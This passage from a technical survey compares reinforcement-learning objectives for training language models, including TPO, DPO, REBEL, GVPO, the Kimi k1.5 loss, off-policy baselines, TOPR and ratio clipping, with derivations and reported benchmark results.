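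TailRL adds a further risk when the reward is partly random, because it can favour an option that earns less on average. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed 0.5 and a 40% chance of 1, its optimal policy takes the gamble five times out of six, since only the gamble can exceed the thresholds above 0.5.

The published gains come mostly from tasks with reliable checkers, such as classification, mazes and mathematics. There, the evidence favours giving hard prompts more weight than GRPO does, especially when users can draw several answers and check them. With a less reliable checker, it would be sensible to inspect the accepted responses on the hardest prompts before giving those prompts more weight.

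## Fitting an exponentiated target within a group

GRPO and MaxRL turn a group of scored responces into one weight per response. We can also use the group to fit the exponentiated target, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Its normaliser $Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. BOLT estimates $Z$ from the samples, but the estimate can be very inaccurate on hard prompts. Other methods avoid estimating $Z$ by comparing responses to the same prompt, since they all share the same $Z$ and it cancels. Target Policy Optimization (TPO) cancels it by renormalising over the group, while DPO, REBEL and GVPO take differences between responses.

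### Renormalising over the group

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, starts from GRPO's standardised rewards, $\hat A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$. Let

$$g_i(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(y_j)}$$

be response $i$'s share of the probability that the policy gives to the whole group, and let $g_i^{\mathrm{old}}$ be the same share under the policy that produced the samples. TPO tilts the old shares towards the better responses,

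$$t_i=\frac{g_i^{\mathrm{old}}\exp(\hat A_i/\beta)}{\sum_j g_j^{\mathrm{old}}\exp(\hat A_j/\beta)},$$

holds these targets fixed, and takes one or more gradient steps on the cross-entropy $L=-\sum_i t_i\log g_i(\theta)$. Kaddour sets $\beta=1$. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the target is the old shares.

To find the gradient, write $\ell_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$. The target shares sum to one, so

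$$L=-\sum_i t_i\,\ell_i+\log\sum_j e^{\ell_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}=g_i(\theta)-t_i.$$

Gradient descent therefore raises a response's log-probability while its share is below the target, lowers it while the share is above the target, and stops when they are equal. Suppose one of eight equally likely responses is correct. Its target share is 0.746, and each wrong response has a target of 0.036. The first step pushes the correct response up with strength 0.621 and each wrong one down with strength 0.089.

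The weighted-likelihood loss is the sum of $-w_i\ell_i$, so its derivative with respect to $\ell_i$ is $-w_i$. With exponentiated weights, it pushes up the log-probability of the correct response with strength 14.1 and that of each wrong one with strength 0.69, however probable they already are. Kaddour's conclusion that the gradient of advantage-weighted regression doesn't vanish at the target holds only if the log-probabilities can move freely. Because all probabilities sum to one, raising some responses lowers others, so weighted likelihood does have a stopping point. But on a fixed batch it stops only when the sampled responses have all the probability, which for a language model means memorising them, whereas TPO stops as soon as their relative probabilities match the target.

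Long responses can make the shares extremely uneven. In a group of two, if the correct response's log-probability is 10 below the wrong one's, its share is 0.00005 and its target share is 0.0003. The push is then about a thousandth of what it would be if the two were equally probable. TPO should therefore learn slowly from correct responses that are much less probable than the rest of their group.

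### Experiments with TPO

Kaddour first compares exact updates on 100 independent bandits, each with ten actions and one correct answer. On each bandit, all the methods move the policy in the same direction, so they differ only in how much weight they give each bandit. In the previous section's terms, TPO's weight at pass rate $p$ is $27/(1+27p)$, which is 21 at $p = 0.01$ and 1.9 at $p = 0.5$. This is close to the maximum-likelihood weight $1/p$, but never exceeds 27. TPO finished with a lower error than GRPO because it gives hard problems more weight.

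A test on handwritten digits separates the effect of the target from that of the scores. The network guesses one digit per image, and its only feedback is whether the guess was right. TPO reached an error of 2.9%, while a plain policy gradient weighted by the same standardised scores reached 7.2%.

The largest differences appeared when small transformers learned to reverse a sequence of tokens. With a separate reward for each token and a vocabulary of 16 tokens, TPO reached 1% error in 102 steps, GRPO in 148 and PPO in 259. In a harder version, the model received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. With eight attempts per prompt, TPO failed on 6.9% of sequences of length 7 and GRPO on 14.5%. At length 10, the failure rates were 7.4% and 50.4%. A second comparison, apparently with the same settings for these two methods, gave 19.0% and 48.7% at length 10, so the size of TPO's advantage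 is uncertain.

In an ablation at length 10, Kaddour removed the old shares from the target, leaving $t_i\propto\exp(\hat A_i)$, and the error rose above 99%. This is probably because an untrained model gets a binary sequence of length 10 right once in 1,024 attempts, so 99% of groups of eight contain no success. These groups contribute no gradient at the first step if the target includes the old shares. Removing the old shares gives every failed group a target of equal shares, so most of the training goes toward making wrong answers equally likely.

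Using the same scores as plain weights also failed more than 99% of the time. That version took several gradient steps per batch without clipping or a KL penalty, so comparing it with TPO doesn't isolate the value of fitting a target. GRPO used both, but its error varied widely with the number of passes over each batch. At length 8 with 32 attempts per prompt, its error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% throughout, so its clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning.

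Kaddour also trained two language models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using 16 responses per prompt. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended at about 85–87%. On graph-colouring puzzles with the larger model, GRPO's score stayed near zero for 300 steps while TPO's reached about 0.96. With the smaller model, GRPO scored 0.81 and TPO 0.96. The puzzle scores are on training problems, and Kaddour leaves larger models and harder benchmarks to future work.

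### Cancelling the normaliser by differences

The definition of the target gives $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the response, so define

$$d_\theta(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and train the policy until $d_\theta$ is the same for every response. When it is, $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and since probabilities sum to one, it must be the target. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the squared loss is

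$$\big(d_\theta(y)-d_\theta(y')\big)^2=\left(r(y)-r(y')-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right]\right)^2.$$

It is zero when the log-ratios of new to old probability differ by the reward difference divided by $\beta$. For the three programs at $\beta=0.5$, the log-ratios of the target (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are $-1.03$, $-0.03$ and 0.97. They rise by 1 for every 0.5 of reward, as the condition requires. TPO stops when the same condition holds with standardised rewards in place of $r$.

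Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this to pairs where a person has marked one response as better. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Substituting the scaled log-ratios for the rewards gives a loss that needs no reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

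where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. If people choose A over B 88% of the time, the implied reward gap is 2, and the loss is smallest when the scaled log-ratios differ by 2. The pairs can come from any sampler, provided that the labels follow the model and chains of comparisons link all the responses. But if every label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, and training has no finite target.

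### REBEL

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared loss with measured rewards. In each round, the current policy becomes the reference and supplies one of two responses to each prompt. The other response comes from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be a fixed dataset or the current policy again. If the model fits every reward difference exactly, each round is an exact step of policy mirror descent.

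Gao and colleagues also analyse imperfect fits. After $T$ rounds with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the sampled pairs, at least one of the policies falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability to $\mu$'s. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the second term is already 0.1. The guarantee is therefore useful only for comparison policies whose responses $\mu$ produces reasonably often. The response from the current policy matters too, because without it the bound could grow with the number of possible responses.

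They tested REBEL on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a human one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, by model size in billions of parameters:

| Method | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed preference dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| DPO on fresh samples | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | 77.9 |
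| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

The comparison with DPO on fresh samples is the most informative, because it changes only the loss. A reward model labels the better response in each pair, and DPO uses only that label. REBEL also uses the size of the gap between the two rewards, and its win rate was 7 to 8 points higher. At the largest size, REBEL's lead over PPO and RLOO is well within the noise of 600 comparisons, and the figures for those two methods come from other papers. REBEL used less time and memory than either, but moved slightly further from the starting model than PPO did.

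In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. After one round of REBEL, the model won 48.3% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, against 44.9% for DPO on the same data. A second round raised this to 50.0%, but the model's score on Arena Hard, another benchmark, fell from 34.5 to 30.4. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting. In image generation, REBEL improved faster than PPO and ended with similar performance.

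### GVPO

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, extend the squared loss from pairs to groups. Group variance policy optimisation minimises the variance of $d_\theta$ within the group,

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(d_i-\bar d\,\big)^2,$$

which is half the average of the pairwise loss over all pairs. Up to a constant, the weight on each response's log-probability is $d_i-\bar d$. At the start of a round, when the policy equals the reference, this is $r_i-\bar r$, the same as in Dr. GRPO. The weights then shrink to zero as the policy approaches the target.

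Zhang and colleagues prove that the exponentiated target is the only minimiser for any sampler that can produce every response the reference can. No importance ratio is needed because $d_\theta$ is constant at the target, and a constant has zero variance under any sampling distribution. Weighted likelihood, by contrast, needs the correction factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/q$. Coverage is still a practical problem because a group with no good response gives no information about how probable a good response should be. If the model can't represent the target, the sampler again affects which approximation it learns.

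With five responses per prompt, GVPO beat GRPO and three other methods on all five mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it scored 20.7% against GRPO's 14.8%. A repeat of the experiment on a smaller model with ten random seeds is better evidence, and GVPO's leads over GRPO there were only 0.6 to 2.0 points. The lead on AIME was clear, but the leads on two of the other tests were small enough to be due to chance.

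Zhang and colleagues also split the loss into a reward term, the variance of $\log\pi_\theta$ and its covariance with $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Removing either the variance or the covariance gave zero accuracy on every test, which is unsurprising because the two belong to a single squared term. Without the variance, for example, the loss is linear in the log-probabilities and has no minimum.

*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loss to distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher. When the reward is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\beta=1$, the exponentiated target is the teacher's distribution. The loss compares whole responses, so the student and teacher can use different tokenizers.

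### The Kimi k1.5 objective

The developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 kept the squared loss but replaced $\beta\log Z$ with the mean reward. With the previous policy $q$ as both sampler and reference, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\left(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)^2\right].$$

The mean reward is usually lower than $\beta\log Z$. For the three programs at $\beta=0.5$, making every squared term zero would require probabilities that sum to 1.39. No policy's probabilities can sum to more than 1, so the best fit is (0.225, 0.322, 0.453) instead of the exponentiated target (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

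Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, prove that this compromise maximises expected reward minus two penalties, the usual KL and a chi-squared divergence from the previous policy. A simple calculation shows where the extra caution comes from. The mean of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean. The term inside the square has mean $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_\theta)$, so the loss equals

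$$\mathrm{Var}_q(d_\theta)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_\theta)^2.$$

This is GVPO's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. The penalty has the largest effect on hard prompts. With a pass rate of 1% and $\beta=0.2$, the exponentiated target has a pass rate of 60%, while the Kimi objective's optimum reaches only 16%. This result assumes samples from the previous policy. No policy makes every term of the loss zero, so a different sampler would give a different optimum.

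Xu and colleagues argue that the caution is useful, since estimating $Z$ from a few samples produces large errors when successes are rare. In their experiments, the version that estimates $Z$ was unstable and could collapse even at a much higher temperature. They trained with 16 responses per prompt and reused each large batch for 16 updates. Averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, accuracy was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
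|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO, a GRPO variant with one ratio per response | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Fresh samples for every update | 18.5% | – |
| Kimi objective, best temperature | 19.6% | 44.0% |

The method clearly outperformed GRPO when samples were reused, but training on fresh samples was nearly as accurate. Another temperature setting for the Kimi objective scored lower, at 17.6%. The method's practical advantage over fresh sampling was speed, since large batches cut the time per token by a factor of 4.6.

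### A different temperature for every prompt

REBEL, GVPO and the Kimi objective use the raw reward with one $\beta$ for all prompts. TPO standardises first. Subtracting the group mean leaves the target unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the temperature $\beta s$ on the original reward scale, as in Mroueh's analysis of GRPO. At $\beta=1$, TPO multiplies the odds of a correct response against a wrong one by the following factors:

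| Correct responses | Temperature | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 20.6 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 10.1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 7.4 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 20.6 |
| 1 of 64 | 0.12 | 3,200 |

The temperature can differ even between two groups drawn for the same prompt. One group's target may multiply the odds between two responses by 20.6, while another's multiplies the odds for the same pair by 7.4. No policy can match both targets, so, unlike with a fixed temperature, the result of fitting many groups depends on the sampler.

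Group size also changes the temperature. In Kaddour's sequence-reversal test, TPO's error fell from 8.9% with four attempts per prompt to 0.36% with 64. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but its target is also much sharper when only one attempt succeeds. Kaddour notes that the test can't separate these two effects.

Standardising helps when tasks use different reward scales, because multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the target unchanged. It also limits the size of each update. In a group of eight at $\beta=1$, the odds between two responses can change by at most a factor of $e^4$, about 55. In another sequence-reversal test, Kaddour found that any $\beta$ from 0.25 to 2 reached 1% error within 141 steps, while $\beta=4$ took 260. This tolerance is plausible because TPO replaces its old policy every round, so the tilts accumulate and the temperature mainly sets the speed.

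With a fixed reference, the temperature determines where training ends, and standardising rewards would change the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference on every prompt. In a group of eight with one better response, TPO's target multiplies that response's odds by 20.6 even if its reward is only 0.001 higher. Under the usual KL-penalised objective at $\beta=1$, the same difference would change the odds by 0.1%.

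## Negative weights and stale samples

Most group methods give a negative weight to any response that scores below the group's average. This is safe with fresh samples, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. With stale samples, the baseline changes the final policy, and negative weights can make the model produce nonsense. The result depends heavily on whether the weights are positive or negative on average.

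### The loss in the logits

Take one prompt and a fixed set of samples, large enough to show the sampler's exact probabilities $q(y)$. Give every response its own logit $z_y$, so that $\pi_\theta(y)=e^{z_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}}$. The weights are $w(y)=r(y)-b$, where $b$ is the baseline, and their mean is $\bar w=\mu-b$, where $\mu$ is the sampler's mean reward. Since $\log\pi_\theta(y)=z_y-\log\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$, the weighted likelihood becomes

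$$L=-\sum_y q(y)\,w(y)\,z_y+\bar w\log\sum_y e^{z_y},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=\bar w\,\pi_\theta(y)-q(y)\,w(y).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the usual target, $q\,w/\bar w$. For the second sampler in the three-program example, (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), the mean reward is 0.055. With a baseline of 0.01, the formula gives $(-0.2, 0.98, 0.22)$. These numbers sum to one, but no policy can give a program a probability of $-0.2$, so there is no proper target.

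The loss also has no minimum, because the failing program has a negative weight and its term keeps falling as its logit goes to minus infinity. Each update on a sampled wrong answer lowers that answer's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_\theta(y)$, which grows as the answer becomes rarer. In on-policy training, the model would hardly ever sample such a rare response again, but training on a fixed dataset keeps reusing it.

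The second derivatives of the loss form the matrix $\bar w\,(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_\theta)-\pi_\theta\pi_\theta^\top)$. The part in brackets has no negative eigenvalues, so the sign of the mean weight $\bar w$ determines the curvature. The loss is convex when the baseline is below the sampler's mean reward, linear when they are equal, and concave when the baseline is higher. On a concave loss, gradient descent moves to an edge, and the starting point can affect which one it reaches.

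We can isolate the baseline's contribution by writing out the change that a gradient step makes to a logit, up to the learning rate:

$$q(y)\,r(y)-\mu\,\pi_\theta(y)+b\,\big(\pi_\theta(y)-q(y)\big).$$

The last term is zero when $\pi_\theta=q$, so baselines are harmless on-policy. When the two policies differ, a positive baseline raises the probability of outputs that the current policy produces more often than the sampler did, regardless of their reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the KL penalty that came from adding a constant to the reward, with its sign reversed.

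### Crossing the mean reward

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out where this training ends. Their method, AsymRE, is REINFORCE on samples from a fixed policy, with an adjustable baseline and no importance ratio. If the baseline is below the sampler's mean reward, the policy converges to

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\max\{q(y)\,w(y)-\tau,\;0\}}{\bar w},$$

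where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with small or negative $q\,w$ disappear. If the baseline equals the mean, only the response with the largest $q\,w$ survives, apart from ties. For the second sampler, the end points are:

| Baseline | Mean weight | Final policy | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.055 | (0.853, 0.128, 0.019) | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.055 | (0, 0.818, 0.182) | 0.591 |
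| 0.01 | 0.045 | (0, 0.880, 0.120) | 0.560 |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 |
| 0.055 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.445 | (0, 1, 0), starting from the sampler | 0.500 |

On-policy REINFORCE with exact gradients would eventually reach the fully working program with any of these baselines. With fixed samples, training favors the half-working program at higher baselines because that program is nine times as common in the data.

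Arnal and colleagues also study repeated rounds, in which each final policy becomes the next sampler. With a baseline below the first sampler's mean, every round raises the mean reward or leaves it unchanged. The rounds reach the best response only if the baseline is below a lower threshold, which in the example is about 0.022, less than half the mean reward. A baseline of 0.03 therefore improves the policy but permanently removes the fully working program. A very low baseline keeps every response but slows progress, as the first row shows.

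They tested this on a bandit with 100 arms, whose rewards were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The sampler's mean reward was about 0.54. With a baseline below that value, the final policy still chose among many arms, and with a baseline at or above it, the policy chose only one. With the original sampler, no baseline produced a mean reward above about 0.89, although the best arm's reward was 0.999. They then ran 40 rounds of 500 steps each. With baselines at or above the mean, the policy got stuck on a poor arm, and with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, it ended with a lower reward than with baselines of 0.5 or less.

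Arnal and colleagues call the loss of variety at the mean a phase transition, but their formula shows a more gradual narrowing. The policy already produces only one response when the mean weight is smaller than the gap between the two largest values of $q\,w$. The sharper drop in the simulation probably comes from unfinished training or widely spaced baselines. The curvature, however, changes sign exactly at the mean.

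The language-model experiments show a clearer change in behaviour when the baseline reaches the group's mean reward. Arnal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, with rewards of 1 and −1 and eight responses per prompt. They updated the sampler only every 250 steps and set the baseline to the group mean plus a shift. Training accuracy tended to improve as the shift rose towards zero, and test accuracy showed a weaker trend in the same direction. Both collapsed when the shift was zero or higher, and they collapsed sooner with larger shifts. In a separate test on the Llama model, all seven runs with a shift of zero collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 were more stable.

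### Lowering the baseline

The simplest remedy is to subtract slightly less than the group mean. With four correct responses out of eight, lowering the subtracted value by 0.1 changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.9. The mean weight becomes 0.1, which makes the loss convex and adds a weak pull towards the sampler. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes this pull as a regulariser that makes the model imitate an older version of itself.

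That imitation also introduces bias. When all eight responses are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so the model trains on eight wrong answers. The sign of the shift is also easy to get wrong. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the method as adding a positive amount to the baseline, which would make the mean weight negative.

A small shift doesn't stop the loss from falling without limit, because wrong answers still have negative weights. Le Roux and colleagues argue that guaranteed stability generally requires a baseline as low as the lowest reward, which removes negative weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K using plain REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline. Training collapsed and most of the final outputs were degenerate, even though only about a third of the samples were wrong and the mean weight was therefore about +0.34.

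The two results may be compatible, because the theory depends on the mean weight on each prompt. With fixed weights of 1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones, the mean is negative wherever the pass rate is below one half. The weighted REINFORCE described in *AGPO* (2026) gives correct responses a weight of $\lambda$ and wrong ones −1, so its mean weight is positive only when the pass rate exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$. A baseline tied to each group's mean avoids this problem.

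In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study when the best policy is a stationary point of off-policy training. They prove that, without a KL penalty, this requires importance ratios for whole responses. With the penalty inside the reward, subtracting the group mean is enough, and the update follows the gradient of GVPO's loss, which can't fall below zero. As a wrong answer becomes less probable, its penalised reward rises until the update stops lowering its probability. At $\beta=0.1$ and with 0-or-1 rewards, this happens when its probability relative to that of a correct answer has fallen by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

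Lowering the baseline still helps in this setting. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the unshifted version requires samples that cover every policy the model could become, whereas with the shift, the samples need to cover only the policy we want to match. This is because imitating the sampler discourages responses that look good only because the data contains little evidence about them. But the shift in their proof shrinks as data grows. For eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.004, far below 0.1. Their result therefore supports the direction of the shift that Arnal and colleagues use, but not its size.

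### Tapering the negative samples

Le Roux and colleagues keep the negative weights but let them fade. Their method, TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE), treats correct responses as supervised examples and multiplies the weight of each wrong response by

$$\min\left\{\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},\;1\right\}.$$

A wrong answer that is now half as probable as when the sampler produced it gets half the weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this scaling keeps the objective bounded, and that any positive lower limit on the ratio would make the objective unbounded. They don't apply the ratio to correct answers because it would slow learning on those that the current policy rarely gives.

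For a single prompt with rewards of 1 and −1, and a policy that can represent any distribution, TOPR has the same optimum as training on successes alone. Both parts of its objective are best when wrong answers have zero probability, and the first part then determines how probability is divided among the correct ones. Any benefit from training on failures must therefore come from faster learning or from generalisation across prompts and responses.

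In the GSM8K experiment, Le Roux and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 questions and trained for one pass over them without generating new ones. TOPR kept improving, while PPO stalled. DPO did better than PPO but much worse than TOPR. Some of TOPR's gain came from formatting. Of the four methods tested (TOPR, PPO, DPO and plain REINFORCE), only TOPR greatly reduced the number of solutions missing the required phrase "The answer is".

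Exact importance ratios matched TOPR in the default setup, although their gradients grew steadily larger. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of wrong samples to 60% and loosened the separate limit on gradient size. Exact ratios then harmed the model, and the share of badly formed solutions rose from 12% before training to 31% by the end. TOPR still improved on the starting model.

The taper can fade too fast. If every token in a 500-token wrong answer becomes 1% less probable, the ratio for the whole answer drops to 0.007. The model then learns almost nothing more from that answer, although it may still make the same mistake in slightly different words.

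### Clipping the ratios

PPO and GRPO limit the effect of stale samples by clipping token ratios. *ASymPO* (2026) explains why training can become unstable when it doesn't use the sampler's probabilities. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but each multiplies a log-probability. If the correct and wrong responses have log-probabilities of very different sizes, their terms no longer cancel.

The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ when the advantage is 1 or −1. PPO clips at 0.8 and 1.2. The CISPO column assumes a cap of 1.2 and no lower limit, and TOPR's ratio is for the whole response.

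| Advantage and ratio | No correction | Exact ratio | TOPR | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, ratio 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong, ratio 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, ratio 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Correct, ratio 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Correct, ratio 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to lower a wrong token's probability by more than 20%, so the loss can't fall without limit. It doesn't cap the downward push on a wrong token that has become more probable, as the first row shows. Clipping also discards data, and Le Roux and colleagues attribute PPO's stall to samples leaving the clipping range. Rare tokens most easily exceed the range's upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability. A small update can raise a token from 1% to 1.3%, but a token at 90% can never rise by 20%.

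Token ratios add another bias, even without clipping, because they correct for how likely the current policy is to choose the next token but not for how likely it is to have written the text before it. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a proper off-policy gradient needs both corrections.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which the developers of the Qwen3 models introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response. *HISPO* (2026) gives it as the geometric mean of the token ratios,

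$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $\rho_t$ is token $t$'s ratio and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the earlier example with a true ratio of about 21,000, $s$ is only 1.01. This greatly reduces the variance, but $s$ no longer corrects the average as an importance ratio would. It also needs much tighter limits than a token ratio. With a lower limit of 0.8, a 1,000-token wrong answer could become $10^{97}$ times less probable before clipping took effect.

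GSPO keeps or drops all the tokens in a response together. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that this can discard many usable tokens, and can also keep a response whose token probabilities have changed a lot, because large changes in opposite directions cancel. For example, if half the tokens become twice as likely and the rest half as likely, $s$ is exactly 1.

The evidence for GSPO is mixed. In the Kimi-objective experiments described earlier, it clearly beat GRPO on the larger model and tied on the smaller one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports GSPO-style runs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without importance weights. The curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit seems to come from discarding drifted responses rather than from reweighting the rest.

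CISPO, which MiniMax introduced for its M1 model, clips the importance weight instead of the token's update. The clipped ratio multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ as a constant, so a token outside the range still contributes. The cap limits the variance and underweights tokens whose probability has risen a lot. The lower limit matters more for stability. A positive one keeps the push on a wrong token from fading as the token's probability falls, as it does in TOPR and in CISPO without a lower limit. Le Roux and colleagues' argument suggests that the objective then becomes unbounded again.

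Plyusov and colleagues compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using groups of eight. Average pass@256 in mathematics was 73.2% for CISPO, 69.3% for DAPO and 64.1% for GRPO. F-GRPO's reweighting raised CISPO to 76.8% and DAPO to 72.5%. The ranking fits the idea that dropping tokens reduces variety, although the methods may differ in other ways.

### Positive-only against signed updates

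Using only non-negative weights removes the cause of the instability. Song and colleagues do this by using MaxRL without a baseline in a system that generates samples and trains at the same time, so stale data still gives a proper target. Wang and colleagues found that infrequent refreshing can speed up learning when rewards are positive.

The drawback is that failed responses don't contribute directly to the update. With fresh samples and 0-or-1 rewards, this doesn't change the direction of the average update on a single prompt, but it makes the update noisier because most responses to a hard prompt go unused.

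Positive weights can also concentrate probability on correct responses the model already tends to produce. In the logit formula, a response missing from the batch has $q(y)=0$, so its logit changes by $-\bar w\,\pi_\theta(y)$. If all the weights are non-negative and the batch contains a success, the logit of every missing response falls, including those of correct ones. A negative weight on a wrong answer raises the logits of the other responses, but it raises the most probable ones fastest, so it doesn't reliably restore variety.

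Signed updates can narrow a policy in the same way. Plyusov and colleagues simulated group-relative updates on 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of that probability moved onto a small subset of the correct responses.

Le Roux and colleagues make the most direct comparison of positive-only and signed training. Removing the wrong answers from the GSM8K data kept training stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The wrong answers helped most on questions the model had rarely or never solved. In a later experiment with repeated rounds, they kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. This method helped less in the early rounds on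 MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

Arnal and colleagues also found that some negative weight helps, since accuracy rose as the baseline approached the mean from below. But the two papers disagree about how much. Le Roux and colleagues measure the share of the total absolute weight that goes to correct responses, which is

$$\frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b)+(1-p)(1+b)}$$

for rewards of 1 and −1. A baseline equal to the mean reward always makes this share 50%. TOPR worked best at 10–20%, whether the actual proportion of correct samples was 10% or 50%. With half the samples correct, a share of 15% means a baseline of 0.7, well above the mean of zero. In the experiments of Arnal and colleagues, any baseline at or above the mean led to collapse.

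The taper probably explains most of this difference. The shares are calculated before TOPR shrinks the negative weights, which happens quickly for long answers, so a large initial weight on failures may be modest when averaged over the whole run. AsymRE doesn't taper, so the same weights would keep their full effect. Neither 10–20% nor a shift of −0.1 is likely to suit a method that handles ratios differently.

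Shifting weight towards successes doesn't help on every test either. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares AsymRE with GRPO on stale samples:

| Test | GRPO | AsymRE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| MATH500 | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| Olympiad | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.3 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
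| Average | 46.4 | 48.4 |

AsymRE leads on average but loses on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems. These sets are small, so some of the losses could be due to chance. The losses are also what we would expect if failures matter most on problems the model rarely solves, as Le Roux and colleagues found on GSM8K.
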